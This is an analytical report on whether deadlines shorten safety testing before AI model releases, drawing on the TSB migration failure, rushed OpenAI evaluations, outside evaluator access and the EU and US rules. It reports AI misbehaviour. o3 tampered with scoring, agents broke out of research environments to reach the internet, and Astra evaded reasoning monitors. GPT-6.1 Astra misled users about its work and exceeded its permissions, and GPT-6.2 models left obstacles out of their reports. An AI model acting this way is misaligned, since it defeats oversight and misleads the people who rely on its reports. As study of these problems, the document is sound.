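TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal until December. The two regulators together fined it £48.65 million. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the former IT chief £81,620, as FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* reports. Freshfields, a law firm, took the decision to mean he should have investigated further and challenged SABIS.

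A supplier's confirmation would be more useful if it gave the result and date of each test, listed the tests still to run, and expired unless renewed before the go-live decision. TSB's tests ended only the day before the board met. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) suggests a "cooling down" period between the end of testing and the decision, to give people time to read the results.

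### When a staged release is sound

TSB did use a staged release. It moved some services early and postponed others, including applications for business accounts, until later in 2018. Whether such a release is safer than waiting depends on four conditions.

A staged release protects testing only if the developer can disable the part it has not finished testing. The cut-down F-35 software left out combat functions, so a pilot could not use them by mistake. Postponing functions gives little protection if everything else needs the untested part. TSB could postpone account applications, but every online customer had to use the new login system, which contained the fault.

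Before release, testers must also test the restricted version as users will receive it, because removing functions can introduce new faults. The F-35 programme improved the stability of its training software before pilots received it. By contrast, TSB went live with two data centres after load-testing only one.

Someone must be responsible for the remaining tests and have the staff and equipment to run them. Withholding money from Lockheed gives the company a reason to finish TR-3, but it does not supply the aircraft that operational testers lack. The restriction should end only when the system passes a named test. If it ends on a set date instead, that date becomes another delivery commitment, and the next set of tests may run late too.

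Finally, the developer must be able to reverse the release. An air force that finds a fault in a training jet can ground it and lose some training, but TSB could not go back to Lloyds' computers once customers had moved. TSB had considered moving them in stages. That would have cost more and been difficult with two separate providers, and TSB believed that Lloyds would resist it. These obstacles made the missing test more important, because TSB would have to repair any serious fault while millions of people were trying to use their accounts.

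## Have customers' and partners' dates shortened the testing of frontier AI models?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. Before releasing one, developers normally run pre-deployment evaluations of its dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Since 2024, insiders have described several of OpenAI's evaluations as rushed. They mostly blamed the company's own launch dates and competition from rivals, and did not mention a promise to a customer. But at least one large customer now has its own timetable.

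### A customer's 30 days

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 set the Pentagon's rule that the latest models should be in use within 30 days of public release. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for measurements of how fast officials deploy AI in the main projects, how much people use it, what it does for their missions, and whether models answer objectively. He did not ask for any safety test of a model before troops use it.

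Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and that officials had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and, unlike NASA's technical authorities, exists to speed things up. It can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so it cannot waive the operational tests of major weapons, which Congress has written into law.

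The rule leaves developers free to choose their release dates, but it gives the Pentagon's own testers little time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If a supplier kept up that pace and the Pentagon installed each version 30 days after release, troops would use each version from day 30 to day 100. Testers who started on the day of release and needed 45 days would finish after troops had used the version for 15 days. If they needed 100 days, they would finish on the day the next version replaced it.

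Testers could start earlier if suppliers gave them models before public release. Hegseth left the delivery arrangements to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which would have to negotiate that early access.

The rule may still affect a developer's own testing indirectly. Fast delivery is now a main criterion for future purchases, so a developer has a reason to prepare the military version while it is still testing the public one. If the same engineers do both jobs, testing may suffer, as it did at the manufacturer that moved its engineers to whichever product was due next.

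The Pentagon can also turn to another supplier. GenAI.mil, its AI website for three million staff, started with a version of Google's Gemini. Air University reported that Hegseth announced a second supplier a month later. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that delays a model for more testing could lose work to one of the other seven.

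The military may also get a different version of a model from the one the developer tested for the public. Hegseth wants models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. If a developer loosens a model's restrictions to comply, its tests of the public version won't show how well the military version's safeguards work.

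Cloud companies that resell models, large customers that build products on them, and investors may also have obtained delivery promises. Outsiders cannot rule this out because such contracts are seldom public in full. Distributors can also slow a release. In August 2025, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 model only as a limited preview on its cloud service because of safety concerns, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025).

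### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The two companies agreed to review new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they established the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told the New York Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had bypassed the safety board. In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and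 that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. In a statement for the same article, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms but did not address the tests in India.

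Shaw's denial is consistent with an earlier statement by a Microsoft spokesperson, who told Semafor in 2023 that the company had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. But Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the joint board, which says the board's processes date to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them.

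Later reports support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises part of a book that the journalist Keach Hagey based on insiders' accounts. According to Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. He also told them that the committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

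Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it. One of OpenAI's directors heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". After the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft reportedly confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This would settle the main dispute, but it comes from a second-hand report in a regional outlet and needs better support.

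None of these accounts mentions a delivery date. If they are right, Microsoft skipped a review it had agreed to, and it could do so because it already had the model. The joint board had no effective way to stop a partner in that position.

The test did produce a warning. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have encountered disturbing behavior from the chatbot months before its declarations of love for a New York Times columnist became front-page news in the United States. Releasing a system to a few users first is useful only if someone reads their complaints before the wider release.

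### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders themselves set the May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. The model was the first big opportunity to apply OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which safeguards before release. A Washington Post article republished in the Sun Journal, based partly on three people familiar with the tests, reported that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry and that testers completed the evaluations for catastrophic risks in a single week. Fortune (2024) reported that safety testing took nine days. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

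OpenAI prepared more carefully than the party invitation suggests. A member of the testing team told the Post that he had raised the tight timing with executives in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also practised for a few weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

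Under this plan, a bad result could have changed what OpenAI released, but not when. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time for analysis. This would have been more of a problem with an ambiguous result, which the group would have needed time to interpret, than with an obvious failure, which would probably have triggered the fallback plan anyway.

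OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had also held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, a form of staged release. The team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team did not want to work that way again. His account and the critics' can both be right, because the evaluators may have finished every test on a list that had to fit into a week.

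The Post's article describes no danger that the tests missed, and employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. It also mentions no customer or partner waiting for the model, so no contractual date is documented in this case. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before these tests, had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

Later in May, OpenAI (2024) said it needed to introduce "additional time for safety testing before major launches", but did not say how much.

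### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A person involved in testing o3 gives a slightly different reason in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

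The pressure on OpenAI came from the market, and its managers decided how to respond. Neither summary of the report mentions a customer or partner to whom OpenAI had promised o3 by a set date, and general customer demand is not a delivery commitment.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had omitted some tests. A determined user may be able to get more out of a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised material such as biology). OpenAI had committed to testing for this kind of misuse, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, included a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. These omissions are stronger evidence of reduced testing than the number of days, because automation can speed up tests but cannot replace ones that weren't run.

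OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for several developers, also had reservations about o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR did its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry on with a task over many steps. METR expected that more work on the scaffolds would have raised the scores.

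METR had 15 days to test o3, compared with about ten for OpenAI's earlier model o1 in 2024. Some readers took METR to mean that it had less time with o3, but All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* carries a correction saying that METR had not meant this. The fall from six months to a few days therefore does not mean that every tester's time declined steadily.

### An update that felt slightly off

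On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lack of time does not seem to have been the main reason the flawed update was released.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One made the model more likely to give answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

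Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

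By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, an option TSB did not have after its move. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account of the mistake does not mention a customer's date, a rival or a shortage of time. Its explanation is damaging enough to be believable, though a company may be reluctant to admit that it rushed. A larger trial of the same kind would only have confirmed that people liked flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, so extra weeks of them would probably not have changed the decision.

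OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and its metrics looked good. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a version and comment on it before launch.

The update is also relevant to a complaint about the o3 tests. Testers often work with checkpoints, which are versions saved during training that the developer goes on to change. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that relying on them was bad practice, while OpenAI said they were nearly identical to the final models. They may be nearly identical in their knowledge of biology or skill at hacking. But the April update changed only the last stage of training for an existing model, GPT-4o, and made its behaviour noticeably worse. Tests run just before the update would have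 missed this.

### What outside evaluators received

Outside evaluators cannot test a model before release until its developer gives them access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. METR has also tested some models without the developer's involvement, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has no power to postpone a launch, though it can publish criticism.

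In February 2025, nine months after OpenAI had promised more time for safety testing, METR got access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. METR also had some of OpenAI's own test results, and it called its evaluations preliminary. OpenAI may still have kept its promise by spending longer on its internal tests.

The figure of 15 days for o3 comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for those two models. Outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch, but OpenAI says METR evaluated the earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, also had early access, as did the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The system card does not give the number of days for either.

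Access to GPT-5, released in August 2025, was considerably better. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, said increased access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

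In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR's summary of this access does not include the number of days it had for testing.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | From one week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Preliminary tests |
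| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Short evaluation with simple scaffolds |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Internal reasoning could reveal more |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Tested an early version of the safeguards |
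| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | More access than usual, days not given | The "thinking" version | Relied partly on OpenAI's answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Result depends heavily on scoring decisions |

No documented customer or partner deadline explains any of these access times. The table covers only OpenAI's models, so it cannot show whether other developers allow more or less time.

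The quality of METR's access seems to have improved between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it had the final checkpoint and access to the model's reasoning. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. They had also reviewed the GPT-5 report. Sato, who worked on that report, said METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said these cuts did not affect the conclusions or tone, but readers cannot check this.

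### Why days are a poor measure

Two weeks of testing in 2026 may cover more than two months did in 2022. One person told the Financial Times that testers took two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. If testers need 60 days on average to find a hidden danger, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, their chance of finding it within n days is 1 − e^(−n/60). The table compares this chance with that of testers who work ten times as fast, first for the same danger and then for one that takes five times as much work to find.

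| Days of testing | Original speed | Ten times as fast | Ten times as fast, danger five times harder to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 11% | 69% | 21% |
| 15 | 22% | 92% | 39% |
| 180 | 95% | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

If automation makes testing ten times as fast, a week now is much better than 15 days were before. If the dangers have also become five times harder to find, most of that gain disappears, and a week gives testers only about a one in five chance of finding them. These figures are invented to illustrate how OpenAI's reply about automation could be right without settling whether a few days were enough for o3.

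Automation also speeds up only the tests that someone has already written. OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update because none of them tested for it, while people who talked to the model noticed that something had changed. A developer that replaces weeks of open-ended exploration with a fast set of automated tests may find fewer unexpected problems, even if it runs more test questions.

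Another reason more capable models need longer tests is that they must be tested on longer tasks, which take more time to design and check. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. In its tests, this was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Evaluating a model that can do a week's work requires tasks of about that length.

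Evaluators can run hundreds of attempts at once, but they have to learn from them one round at a time. They run the model, read its failures, improve the scaffold and run it again. Fifteen days are enough for 15 rounds if each takes a day, but only five if each takes three days. When METR tested o1, a few improvements to the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. After about ten days, METR could not confidently say how capable the model might become with more work.

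A short evaluation is more convincing when it finds a danger than when it finds none. If a model carries out a cyberattack on the third day, evaluators don't need another month to establish that it can. If it fails, the cause may be a limit of the model or a flaw in the scaffold, and finding out which takes time.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 percent of all attempts. A test of 60 attempts would miss behaviour that rare more often than not. On one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate on that task could be from about 7 to 42 percent. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so any cheating it overlooked would have made o3 seem more capable than it was.

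METR said in its post on o3 that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI's summary of METR's findings includes a suggestion to test models during development as well. A developer could give evaluators an early checkpoint for the slow work of building tasks and scaffolds, then have them repeat the most important tests on the final version. That would leave less to do in the last week, and would catch at least some late changes like the one in GPT-4o.

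Developers also need time to act on test results. METR sent OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch.

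## When have AI developers delayed or restricted a release?

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, to do more safety tests. But within a week of that decision it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, although it had not ruled out that the agent could help a novice cause serious biological harm. OpenAI released the agent with the safeguards it would have used if it had been sure of the danger.

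OpenAI pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. ChatGPT agent ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could tighten the filters or withdraw the product, as it had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. It therefore made sense to treat publishing weights differently from releasing ChatGPT agent.

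OpenAI released the open-weight model in August 2025, after running the kind of fine-tuning test that the Financial Times had found missing for other recent models. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for serious danger.

### Precautionary classification

OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent is an example of precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a danger threshold because testing has not ruled that out, then releases it with the safeguards for that danger. OpenAI's safety framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. In cyber security, OpenAI rates a model High if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy break-ins.

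In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with the safeguards for its High level. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cyber security, which it did as a precaution, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By July the company was treating even the cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber security and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

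The main advantage of a precautionary rule is that testers can get safeguards against a danger without having to prove it before the launch date. Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail in the cold, and NASA launched Challenger. A precautionary rule would have given their doubts more weight, but it would also have stopped the launch, because NASA had no safeguard to add to a cold O-ring. A developer can classify a model as dangerous and still release it on time only if it already has working safeguards.

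Suppose that after testing, there is still a 30 percent chance that a model could help with attacks that would cause 1,000 units of harm in total. Releasing it without safeguards has an expected harm of 300 units. Safeguards would reduce this to 15 if they prevent 95 percent of the harm, but only to 150 if they prevent half. The developer can't find out how effective its safeguards are by running more tests of what the model can do. If it is going to apply them anyway, it should spend most of the time before launch trying to break them.

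The developer also has less reason to finish measuring the model, because a good result would only allow it to remove the safeguards. It might fail to notice that the model had also passed the next threshold. If the model was never dangerous, the safeguards make it less useful to legitimate users without preventing any harm.

### Giving some users access first

A developer can also limit who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it wanted defenders to have time to fix those flaws before attackers could use a similar model.

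In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It agreed to the request and shared the partners' names, and the general launch followed 13 days later. The same government also asks for speed, through the Pentagon's 30-day rule.

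OpenAI objected to making this procedure permanent because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. That is a real drawback, particularly if attackers already have comparable tools. Limited access is also a poor test of safeguards against misuse. Trusted partners can report bugs and check whether the model refuses too much, but few will try as hard as a criminal to get around its restrictions.

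### Astra between August and September

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical in cyber security. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

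When OpenAI had similar doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex, it released the model with safeguards. With Astra, it paused the internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, because a model this capable could do damage before release. In July, some of the company's other AI agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a test.

After that incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of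 a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a benchmark for attacking known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on the new benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

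OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release and began releasing Astra two days later. The Next Web (2026) reported that the released version refused to write code demonstrating an attack, and that businesses had no access until an administrator turned it on. OpenAI initially reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, and planned to give vetted security teams a less restricted version later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cyber security.

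This was a staged release, but Astra still had its hacking ability after release, whereas the F-35's training software lacked the combat functions. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added filters and monitors, so the restriction depended on those safeguards working.

### How good were the safeguards?

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The real risk should be lower because the attacker would also have to get past filters and account monitoring. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on these safeguards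 when it announced that they were sufficient.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra would overstep its instructions even when no malicious user was involved. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

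OpenAI acknowledged that these results are less reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers instructed it to. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but much weaker evidence of how well its safeguards would work against a skilled attacker or a model that hid its intentions.

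### The October launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's researchers had raised the security concerns.

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and was less inclined to give up on difficult work. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking, and used outside tools when that could be risky. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting with a hard task. More filters against hacking would not have solved the problem of misleading reports, because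 a model that misreports its work can mislead someone using it for an ordinary purpose.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from a pause in training that OpenAI had begun about a week earlier, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, which lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some managed to "reach the live internet" through flaws it then fixed.

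On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring of released models resembles its internal monitoring, so an independent check of the fixes would have been useful to customers too.

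On 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that when the new models described their work, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. OpenAI was still investigating why. The new models also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more of the riskiest requests. This left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

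Leaving out an obstacle resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much less serious. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether the new model was more honest than the shelved model or whether OpenAI had accepted a lower standard. On most other alignment tests, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, who reviews such safety reports, argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because more capable models are harder to test. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

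### Why OpenAI could afford to wait

OpenAI had other models to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the market for less than a month, and the company announced a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, just after that decision. Sol cost developers a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, judging by prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and the existing ones would earn $90 million without it. A week's delay costs $10 million, whereas a company with nothing else to sell would lose the full $100 million. OpenAI also hoped to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra in later models, so it did not have to write off all the work.

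None of these delays is known to have broken a promise to a customer. Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still would not say when the model would be widely available. It also gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. TSB, by contrast, announced a new date before it had finished planning. OpenAI also faced no penalty for waiting under the Pentagon's 30-day rule. A private contract with a fixed date could have made the decision harder, but outsiders would probably not know about one.

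OpenAI announced its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developers' conference. The conference might have served as a deadline, since the company had used it to present products before. Withholding the model at that point is better evidence of restraint than a delay with no event approaching.

Public attention made caution easier and a release riskier. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, Florida's attorney general was already suing OpenAI, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew exceeded its permissions could have been very damaging then. With less public attention, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

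Rivals were also under pressure to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, which reduced the fear that customers would leave for a faster competitor. But a company can support a general slowdown and still hurry if it thinks others will not keep to it.

These cases cannot show how often test results change a release. A developer that postpones a model for safety has good reason to announce it, since the delay needs an explanation and may improve its reputation. If managers overrule a tester who wants two more weeks, the model comes out on time and the public sees an ordinary launch. Outsiders learned about the hurried tests of GPT-4o and o3 only because people involved spoke to journalists. When OpenAI announced that it had delayed parts of Astra's release, it did not give the original date, so outsiders could not calculate the length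 of the delay.

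## What do laws and company policies require before an AI model is released?

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to set rules for such decisions. The rules differ mainly in whether a developer must finish testing before release or only publish the results it has.

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable models, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26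 arithmetic operations, and most of their requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Rule | Must tests be complete before release? | When are results due? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Yes, but the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | To the regulator by release, or up to 15 business days later |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Published by the day of release |
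| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Published by the day of release |
| OpenAI's safety framework | Not always, because OpenAI can add safeguards against a danger it has not ruled out | State law sets the date |

### Europe's code

A developer that signs the EU code agrees to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. The developer identifies how the model could cause large-scale harm, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Every signatory has to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model.

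The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests don't reveal everything the model can do, or users get around the safeguards. Managers with a launch date to meet therefore can't treat a missing test as a pass, but they can decide that the margin is wide enough to make up for it.

The developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale. The developer does not have to wait for a reply, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive 15 business days late. The developer must still justify the release in an interim report, but the detailed test results and outside evaluators' reports can wait, so the AI Office might first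 see them three weeks after the public gets the model.

The office also needs staff to read these reports. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

### Twenty working days for testers

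The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice called for independent tests before release, for example by the AI Office, according to *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* (The Decoder). *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that there was later talk of dropping outside evaluation, but the final version made it mandatory for signatories. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office.

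A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences that would materially raise it. This second exception might cover a cheap, less capable model but would not cover a new flagship.

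The earlier model does not need to have gone through the code's assessment if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. OpenAI could in principle use o3, which METR tested for only 15 days, as the reference for a weaker model, unless there were reasonable grounds to doubt that o3's risks were acceptable.

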